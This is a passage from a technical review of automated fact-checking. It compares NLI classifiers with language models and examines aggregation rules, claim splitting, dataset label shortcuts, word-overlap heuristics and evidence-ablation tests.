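*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* provides the main test of the relevance-weighted sum, using 2,035 claims from two datasets with very different labels.

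| Correct label | SciFact | CliniFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 296 | 562 |
| Contradict | 152 | 0 |
| Not Enough Evidence | 0 | 1,025 |

Each claim came with one source text, and a search picked five sentences from it. A DeBERTa-v3 classifier scored these sentences one at a time. Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read all five together, with instructions to use only this evidence and to watch for numbers, conditions and qualifiers. None of the models was trained on either dataset for the study.

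| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall, Support | Recall, Contradict | Recall, Not Enough Evidence | False-verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 (NLI) | 37.4% | 0.316 | 68% | 89% | 5% | at least 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.639 | 82% | 27% | 80% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.720 | 74% | 39% | 93% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.794 | 63% | 80% | 96% | 3% |

Always answering "Not Enough Evidence" would have scored 50.4% on accuracy, well above the NLI system, and 0.22 on macro-F1.

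The NLI system had an accuracy of 0.743 on SciFact, within the language models' range of 0.70 to 0.78, but only 0.270 on CliniFact, where the language models reached 0.79 to 0.84. Nearly all of the drop comes from claims on which the evidence is silent, which only CliniFact contains. The NLI system got 47 of these 1,025 claims right and labelled 447 "Support" and 531 "Contradict". Clinical text itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since the published figures work out to about 67% of supported claims recognised in SciFact and 68% in CliniFact.

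One of these silent claims shows what went wrong. Neutral accounted for 97% of the weighted probability, leaving 3% to divide between entailment and contradiction. Entailment had about 1.65% and contradiction about 1.35%. Dropping neutral and rescaling gives

$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{0.0165}{0.0165 + 0.0135} \approx 0.55$$

The exact score was 0.551, above the threshold of 0.52, so the verdict was "Support". The classifier had found almost nothing relevant to the claim in the five sentences, and the rule based its verdict on a difference of 0.3 percentage points. The rule made the opposite error on a supported claim that the classifier rated 96% neutral. That claim scored 0.517, just under the threshold, so the verdict was "Not Enough Evidence". All three language models got both claims right.

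This rule gives "Not Enough Evidence" only in the narrow range where $P_{\text{ent}}$ lies between 0.48 and 0.52, because $P_{\text{ent}}$ and $P_{\text{con}}$ add up to 1 and both must fall below 0.52. The verdict therefore depends on how evenly the remainder splits, not on how much evidence there is.

The researchers had chosen both the rule and the threshold on 166 other SciFact claims, all of which the evidence either supported or contradicted. Any answer of "Not Enough Evidence" was therefore an error, which favoured a threshold near 0.5 and a rule that nearly always picks one of the other two verdicts. The weighted sum scored a macro-F1 of 0.724 on these claims, compared with 0.645 for comparing the highest entailment with the highest contradiction and 0.571 for using only the most relevant sentence. The rule that handles Claim D correctly in the invented example thus scored lower than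 one that doesn't, but these claims couldn't test that difference.

For 61.5% of the 978 misread silent claims, or about 601, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral, so the classifier's output was essentially right and the rule discarded it. If the rule had returned "Not Enough Evidence" whenever neutral exceeded 90%, recall on silent claims would have been 63% instead of 5%. This change would also have rejected some supported claims, but the study gives no count. In the invented example, Claim A would not be rejected because its neutral share is only 78%.

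Some of the remaining 377 silent claims are probably real classifier errors, including contradictions found in unrelated text. The system also labeled 166 of CliniFact's 562 supported claims as contradicted, and changing the cutoff for neutral could not have turned those into "Support". The macro-F1 of 0.316 therefore reflects both the classifier and a badly tuned rule. The language models needed no rule because they received all the sentences at once.

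### Why requiring agreement made things worse

The same study tested a cautious combination that kept a "Support" or "Contradict" verdict only when the NLI system and a language model agreed on it, and otherwise returned "Not Enough Evidence". Macro-F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.739 for Qwen3, from 0.720 to 0.673 for Llama and from 0.639 to 0.599 for Mistral.

| Language model | Wrong verdicts fixed | Correct verdicts overturned |
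|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 178 |

This rule can only change a language model's verdict from "Support" or "Contradict" to "Not Enough Evidence". It can correct a model that gives the first two verdicts on too little evidence, but Qwen3 had the opposite problem. Before the rule was applied, it had already answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims, and the rule couldn't correct any of them. With the rule, its precision on "Support" stayed at 94% while its recall fell from 63% to 49%.

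Answers were more reliable when Qwen3 and the NLI system agreed. They were right on 91.2% of those claims, but they agreed on only 30.8% of all claims. When they differed, the language models were right in 76% to 78% of cases. Two checkers can disagree because one of them is wrong, so disagreement doesn't show that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. The NLI system was right on 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong, and a rule that always picked the better answer would have scored 0.834. Getting closer to that score would require some measure of when to trust each system, which is the idea behind routing claims between models.

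### Facts spread over several sentences

A checker that scores sentences separately can also return a neutral verdict when the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the evidence reads "The trial enrolled only adults over 60. The drug lowered blood pressure." The two sentences support Claim A together, but neither does alone. Each sentence should therefore be scored as neutral toward the claim, and neither taking the maximum score nor voting can recover the support.

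Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, measured a closely related effect. They tested how well several methods rank the candidate sentences for 1,000 claims so that a reader going down the list reaches sufficient evidence as early as possible. Some claims need more than one sentence. In one example, the claim is that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City. Refuting it takes both a sentence saying that *Telos* is by Forevermore and another saying that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis. A ranking scores 1 if the reader reads no unneeded sentences, 1/2 if they read one, 1/3 if they read two, and so on. These are the average scores, grouped by the number of sentences a claim needs.

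| Method | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B, choosing one sentence at a time | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The classifier was nearly as good as the similarity method when one sentence was enough. When the claim needed two, it scored less than a third as much. Alt and colleagues suggest that an NLI model labels a sentence neutral whether it contains half of the evidence or none. The similarity method doesn't have this problem, because a sentence with half of the evidence is still about the right subject. Some of the general decline may come from longer candidate lists, since the datasets with more multi-sentence claims also had more candidates, but every method ranked the same lists.

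The language models did better when they were given the sentences they had already selected. On two-sentence claims, GPT-4o scored 0.64 when it ranked all the sentences at once and 0.73 when it selected them one at a time. A similar procedure made the NLI classifier perform worse.

These scores are for ranking rather than verdicts, but they suggest using a similarity search to find the sentences and the classifier to judge them together. Overlapping passages, like those in FENICE, let the classifier judge neighbouring sentences together, but they don't help if the two halves of the evidence are pages apart or in different documents. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) used a DeBERTa classifier alone as the judge on several datasets. The classifier was right on 91.7% of FEVER claims, but each claim came with the one correct evidence sentence, and FEVER resembles the classifier's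 training data. On two datasets with evidence from several retrieved documents, it was right on 63.9% and 53.6% of claims.

A search can also miss the evidence altogether, especially when the evidence refutes the claim. Dong and colleagues trained a BERT model to pick five sentences for each FEVER claim. It found no correct evidence for 330 false claims and 205 true ones, out of equal numbers of each. False claims more often name something unrelated to the evidence. For "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows", the search returned sentences about NBC's *The Tonight Show* and nothing about the actor. A checker given such sentences will tend to report that the evidence doesn't settle the claim, when the correct evidence would contradict it. Training separate search models for supporting and refuting evidence and merging their results cut the misses to 241 false claims and 112 true ones.

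### Errors from splitting claims

Splitting the answer into claims can introduce errors before scoring starts, though language models rarely misstate the text they split. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 machine-split claims and found one factual error. Another 13 claims made no sense without their context, which is usually a problem for a classifier that is not given that context.

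How finely to split is less settled. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT with human annotators on 277 sentences. They produced different numbers of claims for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those. *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of numerical claims, describes wrong verdicts from splitting both too much and too little. If a compound claim isn't split, it can pass on evidence for only one of its parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that announces a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%. A source might confirm the stimulus and never mention unemployment. Asking the language model to repair its own splits doesn't always help, because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

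The strict remedy is to accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part. This guards against accepting partly supported claims, but it makes false rejections more likely. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of supported parts, and its errors are independent, it accepts only $0.95^4$, or 81%, of supported claims with four parts. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this rule on claims that typically had two to four parts. GPT-4's results hardly changed, while some smaller checkers improved and others got worse. The cost rose two to four times.

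Splitting can also remove the context that made a part correct. Suppose a splitter turns Claim A into "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "The patients were adults over 60". The first part omits the age group, so a strict classifier could reject it even though the evidence supports the original claim.

Dey and Collomosse measured how much the effect of splitting claims depends on the method. They had language models sort each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence slot by slot. On FEVER, this lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 88.7% without splitting to 61.1%, while splitting claims into atomic facts raised it to 93.3%. Qwen3 4B scored 88.2% without splitting, 64.6% with slots and 87.2% with atomic facts. Most FEVER claims contain only one fact, so atomic splitting leaves them nearly whole, but the slots still break them up.

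The opposite danger is that different documents each support one part of a claim but don't describe the same event, which Dey and Collomosse call patchwork aggregation. The invented biography of "Dick Hanley" passes FActScore for a similar reason. To fix this, Dey and Collomosse take the evidence found for the parts and check it again against the full claim. The slots had lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in those ten the second check recovered 53.2% of the loss.

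Studies disagree on whether splitting helps, even for the same kind of claim. *QuanTemp* reports that splitting numerical claims raised macro-F1 by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into yes-or-no questions lowered performance, because some questions drew the model away from the central fact.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute such disagreements to the evidence paired with each part of a claim. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the sentences relevant to it. They then used Qwen3 14B to judge the whole claims.

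| What Qwen3 14B received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen3, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen3, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

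The best result depends on human labels and human-selected evidence, which no automatic checker has. The setup in the last row is closest to ordinary practice, and it scores 13 points worse than not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims from many subjects, splitting without labels or separate evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

The kind of error made on the parts also affected the final verdict. A smaller network scored 11 points below Qwen3 on the parts, but when each part had its own evidence, its labels led to almost the same result for whole claims, 0.584 compared with 0.596. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the smaller network's caution. It returned "unverified" for 35% of the parts, compared with 16% for Qwen3, and a missing label seems to mislead the final judgment less than a wrong one. However, the smaller network's results varied widely between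 runs, and it found only 4% of the false parts, so its caution would be a drawback in a checker meant to catch contradictions.

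## Errors learned from the training data

A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data. If the wording of the claims is enough to predict those labels, the classifier can score well on a test without comparing any claim with its evidence.

### Guessing the label from the claim alone

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI to fit assigned labels, and their writing habits left clues to those labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MultiNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

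The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses often contradicted a caption by using "nobody" or "no", or by writing that someone was sleeping. They tended to write neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose or a reason, which made the sentences longer. They wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because the sample entailment included the phrase "animals outdoors", and both words became clues to the entailment label.

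Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their network did better than always guessing the most common label, and it scored 69% on SNLI. On one dataset made with templates, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a model that read both texts (80.6%). On the other four, it only learned to repeat the most common label, so not every dataset has clues that such a network can find.

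These results show that a dataset contains clues, but not that a particular classifier relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test sets into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs in the first group and 72.7% on those in the second. It must have used the premise to some extent to do that well on the second group. Some of the gap may also come from pairs with doubtful labels, which are hard for any classifier.

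Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained on SNLI's hypotheses correctly guessed 72% of the labels in SNLI and 88% of those in a set written by GPT-4.

FEVER has similar clues because annotators made its claims by altering sentences. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims without evidence. It scored 61.7%, where guessing would score 33.3%, and was only about 8 points behind a leading system that read the evidence. To find the clues, they ranked each phrase $w$ by how common it was and how strongly it went with a label $l$:

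$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log \frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The top phrase for refuted claims was "did not", and 83% of its occurrences in the training claims were in refuted ones. General knowledge could also help a model guess, but it seems to matter less. A simpler network scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and 54.1% with random ones.

Schuster and colleagues then built a test that cannot be solved from the claim alone. They took a FEVER pair, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence confirming it, and wrote a second claim and sentence that both call him American. Each claim is tested with both sentences, one supporting it and one refuting it, so a claim-only classifier can score no better than 50%. BERT, given the evidence as well as the claim, fell from 86.2% accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to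 58.3% on the new pairs. Giving more weight to training claims that went against the clues raised this only to 61.6%. Some of the new evidence is false in the real world, so BERT's knowledge of Wikipedia may have worked against it, though that would still be a fault in a checker that is supposed to judge by the text.

Claim-only scores are best used as a baseline. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with the evidence, so the evidence contributed. On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the claim-only version did better than the version given both claim and evidence.

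### Word overlap mistaken for entailment

A classifier can also use the evidence superficially. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI treat shared words as a sign of entailment. They built a test set, HANS, to test for three faulty rules that such models might follow.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
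| Lexical overlap: accept anything made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete grammatical unit, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

In the blood-pressure example, the lexical overlap rule accepts Claim B because the evidence contains every word in the claim. The subsequence rule accepts Claim C because "the drug lowered blood pressure in adults" appears uninterrupted in the evidence sentence.

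MultiNLI has few training pairs that contradict these rules. Among the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a classifier can keep the rule and learn an exception for negation.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs made from templates, half of them entailments. The four models McCoy and colleagues tested nearly always predicted entailment, and their accuracy was below 10% on most of the non-entailment pairs. BERT misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

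Later results vary a lot. A BERT model in *UNMASK* (2026) scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 52.4% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. Training it to rely less on shortcuts the researchers had identified raised its HANS score to 63.8% but lowered its MultiNLI score by about one point. A DeBERTa-large model reached 79.1% on HANS in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025). But the trained baseline in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) predicted "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs.

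The strongest language models seem to depend much less on overlap. In *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, word overlap alone also reveals many of the answers. On questions where overlap can't help, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to between 83% and 85%, depending on how the researchers selected those questions. GPT-4o's fell from 65.6% to between 51% and 55%.

### Nine models on four fact-checking datasets

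Classifiers that read only the claim remain competitive on some current datasets. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, from August 2026, compared nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact, CLIMATE-FEVER and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The nine were a random-guessing baseline, two logistic regressions, two trained transformer networks, two Llama models, and the top two systems from a 2025 AVeriTeC competition (AIC CTU and SANCTUARY). The logistic regressions and trained networks read only the claims, while the Llama models ran both with and without evidence. These are the macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

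| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | CLIMATE-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | no | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| BM25 with logistic regression | no | 32.1 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | no | 37.4 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Longformer | no | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 28.6 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
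| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 39.5 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

A TF-IDF model given only the claims beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact and by 26.7 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck it also beat SANCTUARY, 59.5 to 31.4, although SANCTUARY did best on the other three datasets.

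Poor retrieval explains part of this. ClimateCheck's collection holds 394,269 abstracts, and BM25's top five contained only about 6% of the relevant ones. Compared with giving the Llama models no evidence, giving them BM25's results lowered accuracy on ClimateCheck by 24 points for the smaller model and 19 for the larger. The scoring exaggerates the harm, because the correct label describes how a claim relates to the abstract that annotators saw. A model that receives an irrelevant abstract and correctly answers "not enough information" is therefore marked wrong.

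Replacing retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence raised the two Llama models' accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets, and the study concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck. On ClimateCheck, however, the gains were only 14 and 15 points. With BM25's results, the two models were right on 28% and 35% of the claims. The gains are measured from TF-IDF's results, but if those gave similar accuracy, the correct evidence would bring the models to about 42% and 50%. Both figures are below the 53% and 54% the models scored with no evidence, and well below TF-IDF's 60%.

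Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, shows the same pattern when given small samples of two datasets with the same prompt and three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51 | 38 |
| retrieved with TF-IDF | 24 | 33 |
| chosen by annotators | 55 | 39 |

Opus got four more claims right on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck, when it was given the correct evidence than when it was given none. It may have learned the answers in training, since AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks. Either way, a high score on these samples is a poor measure of how well a model reads evidence.

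Label noise is a weaker explanation for the claim-only results. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors, and each attributed 38% to wrong or debatable labels, though they agreed only 72% of the time. The 28-point gap on ClimateCheck is much larger than the study's noise threshold of about 5 points. Random labelling mistakes would also lower every model's score, so label noise could give claim-only classifiers an advantage only if annotators made the same mistakes on similarly worded claims.

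The study counts 7,675 CLIMATE-FEVER claims, exactly five times the 1,535 in the evidence-ledger study, so it may have counted each claim once for each of five evidence sentences. If copies of a claim were in both the training and the test data, a classifier could have memorized it, although the study reports removing duplicates.

Fact-checking systems can make errors even when retrieval finds all the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one search found the complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims, and the model had that evidence for 56 of the system's 62 errors on such claims. When evidence was harder to find, more of the errors involved missing evidence. The collection lacked the reference evidence for 37 errors, the search missed it for 28, and the search recovered all of it for 20.

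### Unrelated text mistaken for a contradiction

Contradiction labels in SNLI and MultiNLI depend on the assumption that the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption reference determinacy. For example, all five annotators of one SNLI pair decided that a sentence about a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicted one about a man driving down a lonely road.

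Chen, Malaviya and colleagues paired FEVER claims with sentences from Wikipedia and ran a RoBERTa model trained on several NLI datasets on the pairs. Sentences from the wrong page should nearly always be neutral, but the model labelled them contradictions much more often than entailments, whether the claim was true or false. For example, it labelled a sentence about rare-earth deposits a contradiction of the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal.

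The researchers then hand-labelled 1,143 claim-sentence pairs from FEVER and VitaminC in which the sentence came from the wrong page and RoBERTa had classified the pair as an entailment or a contradiction. They judged 905 of the pairs neutral and 135 impossible to settle, because it was unclear whether the two texts referred to the same thing. RoBERTa's verdict was therefore unjustified in at least 91% of cases. They also trained T5-large, another pretrained network, on different datasets and tested it on the same pairs.

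| Model | Neutral pairs recognised | Contradiction verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on SNLI | 22% | 8% |
| T5 trained on MultiNLI | 42% | 11% |
| T5 trained on ANLI | 67% | 19% |
| T5 trained on five datasets | 54% | 16% |
| T5 trained on five datasets, filtered | 69% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with examples in its prompt | 90% | 37% |

About nine in ten of these pairs had already fooled a similar classifier, so the error rates on ordinary search results should be lower.

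The study's remedy is a filter that removes a training pair labelled entailment or contradiction if shared words make up no more than 15% of the distinct words in the two texts, since such labels probably depend on assuming a shared situation. In the blood-pressure example, the share is 50% for Claim B and 11% for Claim D, so the filter would keep B but drop D if an annotator had called it a contradiction. Filtering improved recognition of neutral pairs from 54% to 69%, but the share of real contradictions that T5 found fell from 92% to 85%, and four in five of its contradiction predictions were still wrong.

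The same fault may explain why FactReasoner's NLI classifier reported so many more contradictions when it compared every claim with every passage.

### Weak recognition of neutral pairs

Classifiers can also mistake neutral pairs for entailments. In *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) split the premise and hypothesis into short propositions such as "dog runs" and "dog moves". A small network predicts which propositions in the premise entail or contradict those in the hypothesis, and a logic program derives the final label. In an October 2026 test on individual proposition pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, the network correctly identified 97% to 99% of the entailments but only 29% to 45% of the neutral pairs.

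That result comes from a network that had never seen a labelled pair of propositions and learned only from the labels of whole sentences, so it does not describe ordinary entailment classifiers. When Feng and Bikakis trained and tested the same kind of network directly on whole sentences, it recognised 78% to 79% of the neutral pairs. When they used that sentence classifier on the short propositions without further training, the full system showed a different bias, finding 95% of SNLI's contradictions but only 9% of its neutral pairs. Short fragments give little indication of whether two texts concern the same thing, which is a risk for any checker that splits claims very finely.

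Overall accuracy and aggregation rules that discard the neutral probability can both hide this weakness. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) trained four DeBERTa classifiers on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables. None of them predicted "not enough information" for any of the 7,890 test claims. Their accuracy was still 68% to 70%, because only 501 claims had that label.

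### Reported speech and expected events

Evidence can contain the words of a claim without asserting it. Suppose the evidence is "The company said the drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60" or "The company expects the drug to lower blood pressure in adults over 60." Neither sentence reports a trial result, and the second does not say that anyone has taken the drug. But both contain nearly all the words of Claim A, and the first contains the whole claim as a clause, so the constituent rule would accept the claim.

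Whether a sentence entails a clause inside it depends on the verb or conjunction that introduces the clause. "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" entails that the judges shouted, but "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not entail that the actors resigned. In HANS, BERT recognised 49% of the cases in which a sentence does not entail its "if" clause. It recognised none of the cases in which a conditional does not entail its main clause, as when "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" is paired with "The lawyer danced".

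Language models have also had trouble telling whether a sentence asserts a given statement. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) extracted statements from sentences such as "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". Various models were only about 65% accurate at judging whether the sentence asserted them in early trials, so the researchers stopped treating embedded statements as facts in their own right. Their main experiments used GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2, both from 2024, so current models may do better.

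Reported speech is sometimes strong enough to support a claim. A typical reader of "Officials said the bridge was closed" would conclude that it was closed. The developers of a checker have to decide which speakers count as reliable and label their training data accordingly.

### Removing, swapping and editing the evidence

Three controls can expose these faults. Each keeps the claim fixed and changes the evidence, as shown here for Claim A.

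| Control | New evidence | Correct relation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the evidence | none | silent |
| Swap in unrelated evidence | "The clinic opened a second site in May." | silent |
| Edit one fact | "In the trial the drug lowered blood pressure in younger adults, but it had no effect in adults over 60." | conflicts |

If a checker still outputs "supports" when the evidence is removed, it is relying on the claim's wording or on facts learned in training. Testing it with unrelated evidence shows whether it wrongly labels claims as contradicted. If a sentence is edited to change its meaning but keeps all its original words, a checker that relies on word overlap will miss the change.

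Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, applied the removal test to language models. A model gives a verdict and cites the sentences it used. The researchers delete those sentences, ask again, delete whatever the model cites next, and repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. If $a_0$ is the accuracy before any deletion and $a_1$ the accuracy after the first, the immediate sensitivity is

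$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

The original verdict still counts as correct after the deletion, so a drop in accuracy is desirable. A model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% would have a sensitivity of 0.75, and one that stayed at 80% would score 0.

Without training for this purpose, the models often kept their verdicts after the evidence for them was removed. On FEVER, Llama 3 8B judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London to be supported. When the sentence stating this was removed, the model gave the same verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence. Keeping a verdict is sometimes legitimate, because FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim but not every relevant sentence, so another supporting sentence may remain. But some verdicts stayed the same through repeated rounds of removal, which suggests that the models were also answering from memory.

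Abstaining may be easier for a model when no text remains, because an empty field is easy to detect, while a page with one sentence missing still looks like evidence. Deleting only the relevant sentences is therefore probably the harder test, and it is closer to what happens when a search fails.

Chen and Li's DeBERTa classifiers also depended less on complete evidence than their accuracy suggests. With the weaker of two retrieval systems, they answered 68.1% of the claims correctly, but only 32.4% of the claims had both a correct answer and a complete set of annotated evidence. More than half of the correct answers came without a complete set. Better retrieval raised the share of claims with complete evidence by 11.9 points but accuracy by only 2.0. Partial evidence is sometimes enough, and a classifier with only two possible answers will often guess right.

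Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a harsher edit, deleting all the nouns from the test pairs. Claim A would become something like "The lowered in over 60". The table shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| Model | MultiNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 72% | 19% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 48% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 37% | 25% |
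| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 17% | 23% |

RoBERTa kept far more of its advantage on MultiNLI than on the other two tests, probably because MultiNLI's clues include negations and other words that remain after the deletion. The prompted models had not learned those clues through task training, but they still kept a third to a half of their advantage.

Deng and colleagues also turned the removal test into a training method, REAL. For each claim $c$, the model sees the full set of sentences $S$ and a copy without the evidence $E^*$. It has to give the correct label $l^*$ and cite the evidence in the first case, and answer "not enough information" (NEI) with no citation in the second:

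$$L = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

Three language models vote on which other sentences count as evidence before those sentences are removed, so that the shortened copy no longer supports the claim. Across four datasets, models trained this way depended more on the evidence than models trained only on complete examples. The method teaches a model to change its answer when evidence is missing, but it includes no examples with edited facts, so a separate test is needed to show whether the model notices when "over 60" and "younger" are swapped.

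## Evidence that limits a claim

Swapping "over 60" and "younger" in the blood-pressure sentence changes its relation to Claim A from support to conflict. Evidence in real documents often falls between the two, because it supports only a narrower or weaker version of the claim.

| How the evidence limits the claim | Evidence | Claim | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It covers only part of the claim | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60. | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60 and prevented strokes. | Delete "and prevented strokes" |
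| It adds a condition | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60. | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults. | Add "over 60" |
| It reports a weaker effect | The drug lowered blood pressure by at least 2 points. | The drug lowered blood pressure by at least 10 points. | Change 10 to 2 |
| It is less certain | The drug may have lowered blood pressure. | The drug lowered blood pressure. | Add "may have" |
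| It is mixed | One trial found lower blood pressure, and another found no change. | The drug lowered blood pressure. | Add "in one of two trials" |

More formally, evidence $e$ limits a claim $c$ if it neither entails nor contradicts the claim but does entail a weaker statement $w$ that follows from it:

$$c \models w \quad \text{and} \quad e \models w$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails". For the claim about adults, the weaker statement $w$ is "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60". $w$ has to keep a substantial part of the claim. Otherwise almost any text about the drug would limit "The drug prevented strokes", because that claim entails that the drug exists.

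Mixed evidence fits the formula less well. Two trials that disagree support a statement about the trials, but they may not support any weaker statement about what the drug does. Evidence can also support one part of a claim and contradict another. "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults over 60 and in younger adults" is partly correct, but the blood-pressure sentence rules out the claim as a whole, so the relation is conflict.

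### Three readings of Claim C

Claim C, "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults", does not specify how many adults it covers, so its relation to the full blood-pressure sentence depends on how the reader interprets the claim.

| Reading | Claim C restated | Relation | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some adults | The drug lowered blood pressure in some adults. | supports | entailment |
| All adults | The drug lowered blood pressure in adults of every age. | conflicts | contradiction |
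| General statement | The drug generally lowered blood pressure in adults. | limits | neutral |

Linguists call sentences such as "Dogs have four legs" generics. A generic can be true despite exceptions, so a three-legged dog does not refute it. If Claim C is read as a generic, it could be true even if the drug failed for a few patients. But in the evidence, the drug had no effect in a whole age group, which is too large an exception to ignore and not clearly large enough to make the claim false. The claim is too broad, and the only label three-way NLI has for that is neutral.

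Claim C could even refer to an average. If half the participants were over 60 and their blood pressure fell by 10 points while everyone else's stayed the same, the average fell by 5 points, and the evidence would support a claim about the average participant. Two annotators could therefore label Claim C differently without either misreading the evidence.

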